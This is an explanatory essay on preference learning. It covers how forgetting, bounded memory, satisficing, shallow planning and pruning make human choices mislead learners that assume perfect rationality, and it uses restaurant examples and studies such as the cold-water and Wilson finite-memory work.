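# How forgetting and limited computation distort human choices, and how to learn preferences in spite of them

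## How choices are used to learn preferences, and how a mistake misleads

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. Economists use it to estimate how people value work against leisure, and recommendation services use it to decide which film or job to show someone. The goal is to estimate the person's utilities (in machine learning, rewards), which are numbers for how much they value each outcome. Nobody can observe utilities directly, so inferring them from behaviour requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how utilities, beliefs and limits together produce behaviour.

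People forget things and can think only so far ahead. Both limits cause mistakes, and many of these mistakes bias choices in a consistent direction. For example, forgetting about a restaurant can only make someone visit it less often. A choice model that doesn't account for forgetting has to treat the missing visits as evidence that the person dislikes the restaurant.

### Running a choice model backwards

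The usual way to set up the problem is Bayesian. The observer begins with a prior, a spread of probability over the utilities the person might have. For each candidate set of utilities, the choice model gives the probability of the choices that the person in fact made; this is the likelihood. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that everything sums to one yields the posterior, the observer's revised opinion. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write it as

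P(θ | choices) ∝ P(choices | θ) · P(θ)

where θ bundles together everything about the person that the observer does not know: utilities, beliefs, how noisy their choices are, and any biases. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed the same scheme as an account of how ordinary people read goals and beliefs off one another's actions.

Most work fills in the likelihood with softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann choice. The probability of an action a is

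P(a) ∝ exp(α · EU(a))

where EU(a) is the expected utility of a, the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by how likely each one is. The parameter α sets the noise. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows without limit they always pick the best option.

Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan (2017), in their online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, illustrate expected utility with Tom, who is choosing a restaurant. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the steadier French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The expected utilities are 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one, so Tom chooses the French restaurant 89% of the time with α = 1 but only 55% of the time with α = 0.1.

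For two options, the formula depends only on α times the gap between their expected utilities, so an observer who knows α can calculate the gap from choice frequencies. Suppose the observer considers only two hypotheses about a diner, that they value restaurant A one unit more than restaurant B or the reverse, and thinks both are equally likely. With α = 2, the probability of a visit to A is 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. One visit to A raises the posterior probability that the diner prefers A to 88%, and a second visit raises it to 98%.

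Choices often come in sequences, where an action matters mainly for what it makes possible later. For example, someone walking to dinner turns left because the restaurant is that way. Models of sequential choice therefore define the value of a step recursively, as its immediate utility plus the expected value of what the person will do next. Softmax turns these values into probabilities at every step, and the likelihood of a whole walk is the product of the probabilities of its turns. Inferring a reward function from a sequence of actions is called inverse reinforcement learning.

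People also do not know everything that bears on their choice. The model treats the unknown facts as hidden states and represents the person's beliefs about them as probabilities, which the person updates as they see more. What an action reveals about preferences therefore depends on what the person believed. In Evans and Stuhlmüller's paper with Goodman, a walker takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. The walker may have wanted the café and been avoiding a tempting doughnut store on the shorter route. Or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop had closed, in which case the walk is evidence that they like the noodle shop, even though they did not eat there. In a simpler example from Steinhardt and Evans's post on the AI Alignment Forum, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew it was closed concludes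 that they wanted a stroll.

The standard models can account for ignorance, but forgetting is harder to accommodate because the agent in these models remembers everything it has observed. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. A learner that models this person as having perfect memory might infer that they want to reset their passwords.

### Random errors and systematic ones

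Softmax allows only for random mistakes. These make a person's choices less consistent, but the person still chooses the better option more often, and the mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The online book says this may fit tasks like throwing a ball or locating a distant sound, but argues that much of human error is different. For example, a man smokes every day even though he knows the health effects, has tried several times to quit and still wants to. Students plan to finish assignments early but finish them just before the deadline. People forget random strings they made no effort to memorise, and they make mistakes in long division even in important exams.

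These systematic errors recur in the same direction, so more data does not average them out. They are also predictable and limited to particular kinds of choice. The smoker may be orderly about his finances. If a learner uses a single noise level for the whole person and raises it to explain his smoking, it will also predict erratic behaviour elsewhere.

When errors are systematic, the option a person chooses most often may not be the one they value most. In an example from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, an agent eats at a doughnut store on two of three occasions, and on the third takes a long detour to a vegetarian café, apparently to avoid the doughnuts. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that did not allow for it inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three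 episodes, 54% judged that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that most people reason as the first model does, but fair evidence that they do not simply count visits.

### Bounds and biases

The smoker and the forgotten password are both examples of systematic error, but the online book distinguishes their sources. A cognitive bound is a limit on memory or computation. Any agent with finite resources has such limits, including robots. For every machine, there is some number of random bits that it cannot quickly put into permanent storage. The book gives the example of a visitor's first walk around a big city. The visitor passes dozens of restaurants, forgets where most of them are, and a few days later takes an inefficient route to find one. Limited computation also prevents perfect planning, which requires considering every possible sequence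 of actions and observations. The number of sequences grows very quickly as the problem gets larger.

The book uses "cognitive bias" to mean an error that only humans make, on problems that look trivial for a simple computer program. Its main example is time inconsistency. When offered $100 after 30 days or $110 after 31, most people choose the $110, but many of them switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives. The arithmetic is no harder on day 30, so a shortage of memory or computing time does not seem to be the cause.

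The authors say in a footnote that they do not presuppose a well-established scientific distinction between biases and cognitive bounds, and that many researchers regard biases as by-products of shortcuts that are themselves well adapted to those bounds. If those researchers are right, the two categories partly overlap. Evans and colleagues still separate them in the slides for the 2016 paper, where they list forgetting and limited computational ability under "bounded cognition", apart from the biases that behavioural economists study.

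It is debatable whether giving in to temptation is a mistake, since a smoker who lights up does, in some sense, want the cigarette. Forgetting is a clearer case. If someone would have gone to restaurant A had they thought of it, and a reminder is enough to change their choice, the original choice is poor evidence of what they want. Cognitive bounds therefore offer a relatively clean test of whether a learner can distinguish a person's limits from their preferences.

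### The forgotten restaurant

Suppose a person values an evening at restaurant A at 2 and an evening at restaurant B at 1, and chooses by softmax with α = 2. With both places in mind they pick A with probability

exp(2 × 2) / (exp(2 × 2) + exp(2 × 1)) = 0.88

Now suppose that they often forget A. Their recall rate for A, the probability that they remember it when choosing, is 40%. On all other evenings they think only of B, so they go there. Over many evenings, they eat at A about 35% of the time (0.4 × 0.88).

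A learner has the record of visits. It has the right value of α and the right formula, and it makes one false assumption, that the person always has both restaurants in mind. Solving the softmax formula for the gap in utility gives

U(A) − U(B) = (1/α) · ln(P(A) / P(B)) = ½ · ln(0.352 / 0.648) ≈ −0.30

The true gap is +1, so the learner has the order of the two restaurants backwards. A service that acted on its estimate would steer the person towards the restaurant they like less. With these utilities, the same reversal happens at any recall rate below about 57%, because A then gets less than half of the visits.

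Changing the noise setting cannot fix this mistake. If A is the better option, softmax gives it at least half of the visits at every value of α from zero upwards, so it cannot produce a share of 35% for someone who prefers A. Assuming a different α can shrink the learner's estimate towards zero, but it cannot correct the sign.

Observing more evenings doesn't correct the error either. The estimated gap stays centred on −0.30, while its standard error falls from about 0.23 after 20 evenings to about 0.10 after 100 and about 0.03 after 1,000. A Bayesian learner might start with even odds between the true gap of +1 and a gap of −0.30. Each visit to B then multiplies the odds in favour of −0.30 by 5.4, and each visit to A multiplies them by 0.4. After 20 evenings with seven visits to A, the odds are nearly six million to one against the true gap.

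The learner here is using a misspecified model, one that leaves out the process that produced the choices. Steinhardt and Evans show false confidence growing in the same way in a simulation of a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. One learner's model assumed that Alice plans perfectly apart from softmax noise. After she had put the task off for six days, this learner was very confident that she did not care about finishing it. A second learner, whose model allowed that Alice might overweight the present, never became confident of that. When Alice finally did the task, the first learner had to revise its estimate sharply, and it could explain her behaviour only by supposing that her choices were very noisy.

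Unlike Alice's deadline, the forgotten restaurant never produces a choice that surprises the learner. The visit frequencies settle at 35% and 65%, and a utility gap of −0.30 predicts them perfectly, so checking the model against more evenings of the same kind would not reveal the error. A learner that knew the recall rate was 0.4 could divide 0.35 by it to get 0.88, the probability of choosing the restaurant when it is remembered, and so recover the true gap of +1. But the visit record does not contain the recall rate, and other combinations of recall rate and preference fit the record equally well.

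### Rival responses

Researchers disagree about how a learner should treat such mistakes. Some keep softmax and treat them as random noise around the best choice, mainly because the formula is simple and easy to work with. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead simulate the limit itself and infer both a person's goals and how much computation the person had available. Others look for a more general source for the pattern of mistakes. They either derive it from the best use of limited memory and computation, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020) do in *Resource-rational analysis*, or learn it from data. The most sceptical researchers deny that a settled preference lies beneath the mistakes at all, and they can cite a circularity described in *What are biases, anyway*. If a person's ideal preferences are defined as whatever remains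 after removing the biases, the biases can't then be defined as departures from those preferences.

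## How forgetting produces predictable mistakes

The person visited the forgotten restaurant less often because they did not think of it. Even when a person remembers every option, memory can distort what they believe about each one. These two failures shift choices in different directions, so an observer who assumes perfect memory will infer a different false preference from each.

### Options that do not come to mind

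In the earlier example, the person remembered restaurant A on 40% of evenings, whatever kind of evening it was. Real recall depends on the situation, because memory works by association. *Memory, Attention, and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2020) builds an economic model on two textbook findings about memory. The first is that a cue brings to mind things that resemble it. The second is that those things block others, which psychologists call interference. For example, someone listing white things in a kitchen who has just thought of milk is more likely to think of yogurt and less likely to think of flour. Interference also occurs when people memorise pairs of words, where a word that belongs to many pairs is a poorer reminder of each of its partners.

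Suppose the same diner, who values A at 2 and B at 1, associates A with weekends, and so remembers it 80% of the time on Saturdays and 20% of the time on weekdays. With the same softmax rule, they eat at A on 70% of Saturdays and 18% of weekdays. A learner that assumes the diner always has both restaurants in mind will conclude that their taste changes with the day of the week, although they would enjoy A more than B on any day.

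Recall also varies by chance, so someone may remember one set of experiences this week and another next week. *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, by the economists Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, models such people when they remember only a small part of their past. Their beliefs and choices keep fluctuating however much experience they accumulate. To an observer, someone who still switches between two options after hundreds of tries looks close to indifferent.

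### Recall cued by similarity

Cues also change how much an option seems to be worth. In the model that Bordalo and colleagues propose, every encounter with a product leaves a memory of its quality, its price and the setting. A person considering a purchase recalls past encounters, giving more weight to those that resemble the present one, and averages them. The result is a norm, the quality and price that feel normal. When the person can see the actual quality q and price p, their valuation is

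q_n − p_n + σ_q · (q − q_n) − σ_p · (p − p_n)

where q_n and p_n are the norms, and σ_q and σ_p are the weights that the person gives to surprises in quality and price. If both weights equal 1, the norms cancel and the valuation is q − p, which the model takes to be the person's true utility. But small surprises get little weight and large ones get a lot.

The paper's running example is a bottle of water at an airport. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the bottle costs $4 and two travellers would each get $5 worth of enjoyment from it, so both would be better off buying it. The first has only ever bought water in town for about $1.50, and seeing the airport price raises their norm only to $2. The second flies often and has a norm of $3.50. Say the first gives the price surprise, which is the price minus the norm, a weight of 2 and the second gives it a weight of 0.5. The first traveller's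 valuation is 5 − 2 − 2 × 2 = −1, so they don't buy the water. The second's is 5 − 3.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so they do. A learner whose choice model leaves out memory must infer that the first traveller values the water at less than $4.

Households that move from an expensive American city to a cheaper one tend to pay more rent than comparable locals, and those that move the other way tend to pay less. In *Memory and Reference Prices*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer attribute this to the rents that movers remember. A learner that saw only the new lease might instead infer an unusual taste for expensive or cheap housing.

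Sometimes the only cue is the setting. Busse and co-authors found that people are more likely to buy a convertible if it is sunny on the day of the test drive, even if they have owned one before. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang found that catalogue orders for winter clothing jump on very cold days, and that customers are more likely to return items ordered on those days. The returns suggest that the cold-day orders overstated what customers wanted, which a preference learner could not tell from the orders alone. *Memory, Attention, and Choice* proposes that cold weather brings cold days to mind and interferes with memories of warm ones, so winter clothing seems more useful than it will be.

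Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin had already proposed another explanation, that people mispredict their own tastes because they assume their future feelings will resemble their present ones. Bordalo and colleagues reply that this explanation gives past experience no role, yet sunshine increases convertible sales more in Chicago than in Miami. Chicagoans have many memories of bad weather, which a sunny day can crowd out. The difference fits the memory account, but the two cities also differ in other ways that affect the appeal of a convertible. A sharper test would be to remind Chicago buyers in the showroom that winter is coming. The memory account predicts that some of them would change their minds.

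Laboratory experiments can isolate a cue's effect on memory because the experimenter chooses the cue. In *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann (2020) showed people good and bad news about hypothetical companies and attached the same story and image to identical pieces of news. New good news therefore reminded participants of earlier good news more than of earlier bad news, and they overreacted to it when judging the company. How much they overreacted depended on how closely the stories tracked the news and how much opportunity they had to forget. An investor who overreacts this way would buy after good news and sell after bad, and an observer could mistakenly conclude that the investor enjoys trading.

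### Old evidence that fades

Forgetting can be gradual, so that recent experiences count for more than older ones. Suppose a diner has had ten good meals at a restaurant, each worth 1, followed by one bad meal worth 0. With perfect memory, the average is 10/11, or 0.91. If each meal instead counts half as much as the one after it, the bad meal has a weight of 1, the meal before it 1/2, the one before that 1/4, and so on back to 1/1,024 for the first. The ten good meals together weigh 0.999 out of a total of 1.999, so the average falls to 0.50 and the diner leaves for a restaurant whose meals are worth 0.7.

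When a diner leaves a restaurant with an average of 0.91 for one worth 0.70, a learner that assumes perfect memory can either treat the move as noise or look for another preference that makes up the 0.21 difference. A taste for variety is an obvious candidate, since the diner had just eaten at the same place eleven times.

Even a thousand good meals beforehand would not have kept the diner there. The weights never add up to more than 2, so the latest meal always has at least half of the total. With these eleven meals, the diner would have stayed only if memories had faded more slowly, with each meal keeping at least 71% of the weight of the one after it.

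While the diner stays away, the weights on past meals all shrink by the same proportion, so the average stays at 0.50. If a friend then takes the diner back and the meal is good, the average rises to 0.75 and the diner goes regularly again until the next bad meal. The result is a record of regular visits broken up by long absences, which looks even more like the behavior of someone who tires of places.

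Zhang and Yu, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, found this kind of discounting in data that Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers had collected from 451 people. Each person played 20 games, and in each game chose 15 times among four options. Each option gave a reward with its own probability, which the player had to discover by trying it. The probabilities stayed fixed throughout a game, and the experimenters had told the players so.

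Zhang and Yu compared two models of how players learned. In the fixed belief model, the player assumes that the probabilities never change and weighs all outcomes equally. In the dynamic belief model, the player assumes that before each choice an option keeps its old probability with chance γ, and otherwise draws a new one at random. The player's belief before each choice is therefore a mixture:

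belief now = γ · (belief after the last choice) + (1 − γ) · (initial belief)

A γ of about 0.81 fit the players' choices best, which means the players behaved as if the probabilities changed about every five choices. On that assumption, an outcome from ten choices ago has only a 12% chance of still being relevant. The model that predicted choices best combined these beliefs with a rule that looks only one exploratory choice ahead. Its advantage over the same rule with a belief that the probabilities are fixed was small (p = 0.048). The advantage was much clearer with a cruder rule, which usually picks the best-looking option and otherwise explores at random.

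The mixture also changes a player's opinion of options they aren't choosing. The fitted initial belief put the average chance of a payout at 0.38, so an option the player rates at 0.80 drops to 0.53 after five choices of other options, and one rated at 0.10 climbs to 0.28. The player therefore loses confidence in options they had rated highly but not chosen recently, and retries ones they had rated poorly. A learner that assumes fixed beliefs would interpret both habits as a preference for variety.

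Zhang and Yu attribute the discounting to mechanisms that help people adapt to a changing world and that operate even when the world is stable, not to memory loss, despite the word "forgetful" in their title. The design of the game supports them, because the screen showed every option's successes and failures so far, so players had little need to remember the totals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people discount old outcomes but weak evidence that they forget them. The distinction matters for a learner designed to help people, because a reminder of past outcomes would correct a forgetful person but would not persuade someone who thinks those outcomes are out of date.

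### A fixed number of memory states

As memories fade, people give too much weight to the latest evidence, but a limit on how much they can store can lead them to give too much weight to the earliest.

Suppose that a restaurant is either good or bad, with even odds. A good one serves a good meal 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. A diner who remembered every meal would eventually know which kind it was. But suppose the diner's memory can only be in one of m states, like a dial with m positions, and that each meal can move the dial according to some unchanging rule. The diner cannot count meals or look back at earlier ones. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the lowest long-run probability of error for any such rule. When the two possibilities are equally likely, their formula reduces to

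P* = 1 / (1 + γ^((m − 1)/2))

Here γ is the strength of the most favourable piece of evidence divided by that of the most unfavourable, which is not what it means in Zhang and Yu's model. A good meal is 1.5 times as likely at a good restaurant as at a bad one, and a bad meal is 1/1.5 times as likely, so γ is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. With three states, the best possible diner is still wrong 31% of the time after an unlimited number of meals. The error falls to 16% with five states and 4% with nine.

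Getting close to this limit generally requires moving the dial partly at random. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proved that for any fixed number of states, there are problems in which every rule with that many states and no randomness does little better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right. Some of the apparent noise in a person's behaviour could therefore come from using a small memory well.

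Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, asked what rule is best for someone who expects a long run of evidence but does not know when they will have to decide. With an odd number of memory states, the person starts in the middle one. A favourable signal moves them up one state, and an unfavourable one moves them down. In the top or bottom state, they ignore contrary evidence almost every time. For the diner with five states, the top state is equivalent to remembering four good meals and no bad ones, which makes the restaurant 84% likely to be good. The diner stops updating at that level of confidence, while someone with perfect memory would keep updating until nearly certain.

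The person tends to stay in an end state because that is where they are best informed, so they want to be in one when they decide. But if they never left, they would learn little from reaching one, because a short run of luck early on could have put them there for good. In the example, a diner who never left the first end state they reached would be wrong 31% of the time, the same as someone with three states instead of five. The best rule is to leave the end states rarely, but often enough that the person will probably move between them before deciding.

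This is why early impressions persist. Two meals can take the five-state diner from the middle to either end, and the first verdict may then last for a long time. Nearly a third of these verdicts are wrong. An observer who sees the diner keep returning to a mediocre restaurant despite repeated bad meals would conclude that the diner likes it. If the diner can only learn about a restaurant by eating there, an unfavourable first verdict may last even longer, because the diner stops going and so gets no evidence that could correct it. *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* (Cover and Hellman, 1970) analyses a problem of this kind, where each choice also determines what the person observes.

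The same evidence can even lead two people to opposite opinions. In a restaurant version of Wilson's example with four memory states, two diners eat together on three nights and have a bad meal followed by two good ones. One starts in state 2, so the bad meal takes them to state 1, where they probably ignore the good meals. The other starts in state 3, drops to 2 and then climbs to 4. They now hold opposite opinions, and an observer who knows only that they had the same meals would infer that they have opposite tastes.

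Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They gave the same studies on whether capital punishment deters crime to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it, and nearly all became more convinced of their original view. The result shows that opinions can diverge in this way. But as Wilson describes it, the experiment did not vary how much the students could remember, so it cannot show that limited memory was the cause.

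Over a long enough history, the pattern reverses. The diner eventually leaves the end state, the effect of the starting point wears off, and the most recent meals matter most. So a learner cannot assume that a person with limited memory always overweights the first evidence or always the last.

When meals come in many grades, the best rule for a very long run of evidence uses only two of them, the one that most strongly suggests a good restaurant and the one that most strongly suggests a bad one. A diner following this rule would react to a superb or terrible dinner but ignore everything in between, and so would seem to an observer not to care about ordinary differences in quality.

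### Remembered and experienced utility

So far, the diner has remembered correctly whether a meal was good, but people can also misjudge how an experience felt. Experienced utility is how good or bad something is moment by moment, and remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been. People usually choose based on remembered utility.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, used cold water to separate the two. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The experimenters balanced hand and order across students, so the trials differed systematically only in the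 extra half minute of pain. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 students chose the longer one.

The students had turned a dial throughout to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. During the long trial's extra 30 seconds, it fell by 2.65 points. In the researchers' earlier studies, the average of the worst and last moments had predicted people's later judgements well, while duration added little. Applied to these averages, that rule gives about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one, so it predicts that the students would remember the long trial as less unpleasant even though it contained more pain.

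Differences between the students fit this explanation. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, six chose the short one. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so constant reporting had not created the preference.

An observer who saw only the choice would infer that these students preferred 90 seconds in cold water to 60. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that students offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep a hand in the slowly warming water, though they did not test this. They also found no sign that the students were accepting more pain in exchange for a nicer memory. When asked to compare the trials, most students said that the long one had caused less discomfort overall, which cannot be right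 if it included all the pain of the short one and more.

Most of the students, however, knew which trial had lasted longer, so their mistake was not quite forgetting. Six got it the wrong way round and nine noticed no difference, but the rest were correct. Their answers about duration had almost no relation to their choices. The researchers conclude that the students had the information and did not use it. Telling people how long each trial lasted might therefore change few choices.

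A system that learns preferences in order to serve them also raises the question of which utility it should serve. Broome (1996) raises this question for doctors in *More pain or less?*. If a doctor prolongs a painful procedure so that it ends more gently, the patient will suffer more but judge the whole episode less bad. A learner trained on patients' choices or ratings would favour prolonging the procedure, while one trained on reports of pain during it would favour stopping.

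### Failing to foresee one's own forgetting

Some choices depend on what a person expects to remember later. Suppose a shop sells one phone for $85 and a nearly identical one for $100, with a $30 rebate for customers who post a form within a month. A customer thinks they have a 90% chance of remembering the form, which makes the expected price of the second phone $73, so they buy it. Their real chance is 40%, so the expected price was actually $88, more than the price of the first phone. They forget the form and pay $100.

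A learner that assumes perfect memory draws two false conclusions about the customer. Because they left $30 unclaimed, it infers that posting a form is more than $30 of trouble to them. The rebate then can't explain their purchase, so it infers that they like the phone with the rebate at least $15 more than the other phone. Adding the real recall rate of 40% to the model explains the unclaimed rebate, but the learner still concludes that the customer likes the phone with the rebate at least $3 more. To get the preference right, the learner also needs to know that the customer thought they had a 90% chance of remembering.

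*Forgetting We Forget* (Ericson, 2011) treats this gap between expected and actual memory as a form of overconfidence. People can also be overconfident about the past, by assuming that what they remember is a fair sample of what happened. Conlon asked participants to list a set of classes from memory and separately measured their beliefs about those classes. Errors in the beliefs closely followed what participants could recall, as they would if people assumed their memories were representative.

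How unaware people are of their own forgetting is less clear. Gorgulu assumes the opposite, that people know they may forget. Both can be true, because people can know that they forget without knowing how much or what kinds of things they forget. In the published version of *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) find that their main results still hold for people who know that they sometimes forget, as long as they do not realise that their memory favours some experiences over others and do not draw conclusions from their own past actions.

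Choices would be no easier to interpret if people accurately predicted their own forgetting. A customer who knew they had only a 40% chance of posting the form would buy the $85 phone. A learner that assumes perfect memory would treat the other phone as costing $70 after the rebate, and so infer that the customer paid $15 more to avoid filling in a form.

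## How limited computation produces predictable mistakes

Even with a perfect memory, nobody could work out the best plan for most problems, because there are too many plans to compare. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone who makes N decisions in a row, with K options each time, faces K^N possible sequences. Suppose a diner on a budget is planning a week of meals at ten restaurants. Tonight's choice affects what they can afford tomorrow, so they can't choose each evening's restaurant separately. There are 1,000 plans for three evenings and 10 million for seven. A person who could compare a thousand times as many plans could plan only three more evenings ahead.

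In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon estimated that from the middle of a chess game, there are about 10^24 ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. When he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. People use shortcuts like this all the time, and they tend to err in a direction that depends on what the shortcut leaves out.

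### Taking the first acceptable option

Simon proposed that people often set an aspiration level, the least that would satisfy them, and take the first option that meets it. This is now called satisficing. His example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, any amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and three more days remain after today. Simon showed that the best rule is to accept an offer only if it beats the average price the seller would get by waiting and choosing well from then on. On the last day the seller has to take any offer, which brings in $15,000 on average. The day before, they should therefore refuse anything below $15,000, which raises the average to $16,250. The same calculation for the day before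 that gives an average of $16,953, so the seller should refuse anything below $16,953 today.

A satisficing seller who receives an offer of $16,000 today will take it. An observer who assumes the seller did the calculation must infer that the seller would give up at least $953 to avoid waiting, even though the seller may not mind waiting at all. Simon pointed out that the calculation requires the seller to know how likely each offer is on every future day, which real sellers don't know.

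When all the options are available at once, the choice depends on the order in which the person looks at them. A renter who would accept any flat worth at least 5 to them, and who starts at the top of a list of flats worth 6, 8 and 9, takes whichever is listed first. If most renters search this way, the top flat on a website will be chosen most often. A learner that treats popularity as preference will then recommend keeping that flat at the top, and later choices will seem to confirm that renters prefer it.

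Simon also suggested that aspiration levels rise when acceptable options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce. A renter might therefore refuse a flat in the first week of a search and accept an identical one in the sixth, which looks like a change of taste. The same adjustment makes the renter choosier in a market full of good flats, which limits how much they lose by taking the first acceptable one. These proposals are plausible, but Simon acknowledged that he based them on casual observation, and his paper has no data on how often people choose this way.

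### Looking only a few steps ahead

Someone can consider every option and still overlook later consequences. Suppose a school leaver can take a job worth 3 this year and 3 next year, or an apprenticeship worth 1 this year and 8 next year. If they compare only this year, they take the job, although the apprenticeship is worth 9 in total and the job 6. An observer who assumes the school leaver considered both years would conclude either that they care less than 40% as much about next year as about this one, or that something they dislike about the apprenticeship lowers its value to them by at least 3. A careers service that believed either explanation would keep offering them jobs with quick rewards.

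The puzzles in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) make the same kind of mistake easy to see. Players trace a path through a grid on their phones, collecting gems without passing through any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan as many as eight gems ahead to avoid it.

People often seem to cope with limited time by looking less far ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a task in which disks of different sizes scrolled down a touchscreen while people traced the most rewarding path through them. People preferred to plan fewer steps or update their plans less often rather than judge the disks less precisely.

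*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measures how far ahead people look in a game similar to noughts and crosses. Players take turns on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four pieces in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so nobody can search it exhaustively. The researchers' model of a player scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row, but sometimes overlooks a pattern. It then explores possible continuations, always extending the most promising line of play. Planning depth is the length of the best line it has found when it stops.

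The model, fitted to games among 40 people, correctly predicted 41% of the moves held back for testing, far more than chance. The squares it searched also resembled those that players looked at in a small eye-tracking experiment, which is some evidence that the model captures how people think about a move as well as which move they choose.

The model fits individual players best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. The researchers warn that people probably plan the later moves only loosely. The model also tends to keep searching after its decision has settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates of depth. Comparisons between players are therefore more reliable than the exact depth estimated for any one player.

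People who are new to a game probably look fewer moves ahead than experienced players. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) argues for the view in its title, and compares its model of a newcomer with an expert model that searches about five moves deep. That depth comes from van Opheusden and colleagues' data on people who had played for hours. A preference-learning system that assumed the same depth for someone buying their first house would probably overestimate how much the buyer had thought through.

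### Ignoring what lies beyond a loss

People also look further ahead along some branches of a decision tree than others. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and every move brought a fixed gain or loss. Starting from a random box, they had to make between two and eight moves and earn as much as possible. There are 256 possible sequences of eight moves.

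Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the volunteer's group. The largest gain was 140 in every group, and it sometimes came right after the large loss. In the group that stood to lose 140, there was always an equally good route that avoided the loss. In the other groups, avoiding the loss could mean a lower total, and the difference was greatest in the group that stood to lose only 70.

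Huys and colleagues fitted models in which a person imagining a sequence of moves might stop at any step and ignore everything after it. The data clearly favoured a model with a separate stopping probability for large losses. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, this probability was higher than the one for other moves. The researchers call this tendency to stop at large losses pruning, because the person cuts off a branch of possible sequences without evaluating it.

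Pruning can make someone seem to hate losing. A loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 40, but a person who stops thinking at the loss values the sequence at −100. An observer who assumes that the person considered both steps can reproduce that value only by supposing that losing 100 feels like losing 240. The volunteers disliked losses somewhat, giving the largest loss about 1.4 times the weight of an equally large gain, but after allowing for this, the models with pruning still fitted better than those without it.

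In a three-move problem, volunteers were often willing to take a large loss to reach a larger gain after it. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. A simple dislike of losing 70 points would not explain this difference, because it would not depend on how many moves came before the loss.

Habit caused a different mistake in the same experiment. From one of the boxes, a move that lost 20 points led towards the large gain, and volunteers made it 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, they could not reach the gain, and the other button earned 20 points. They still chose the losing move about 40% of the time. An observer who ignored the influence of past rewards would have to conclude that volunteers sometimes gave up 40 points just to visit a box.

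Later research supports pruning in general more firmly than the particular role of losses. Kuperwajs and colleagues still list pruning among the main findings about human planning in their 2026 review. The four-in-a-row model also prunes, but it cuts off any branch with a low estimated value. Van Opheusden and colleagues do not include pruning among the components they found essential for predicting moves. Pruning also varies between people. In the original experiment, which tested only healthy volunteers, those with more signs of low mood were more likely to stop thinking at a large loss. A learner would therefore need to estimate pruning separately for each person.

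### Judging from a few imagined outcomes

A person can choose by imagining a few outcomes and picking the option that does best in them, rather than working out the expected utility of each option. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) collect evidence that people often do this. For example, Griffiths and Tenenbaum told people that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked them to predict its total baking time. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction, but individual answers varied about as much as the baking times that were still possible, as if each person had thought of only one or two cakes.

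When Vul and Pashler asked the same person to guess the same quantity more than once, the errors in the guesses were largely independent. Different life experiences, such as having baked different cakes, cannot explain this, though they could also make answers vary between people.

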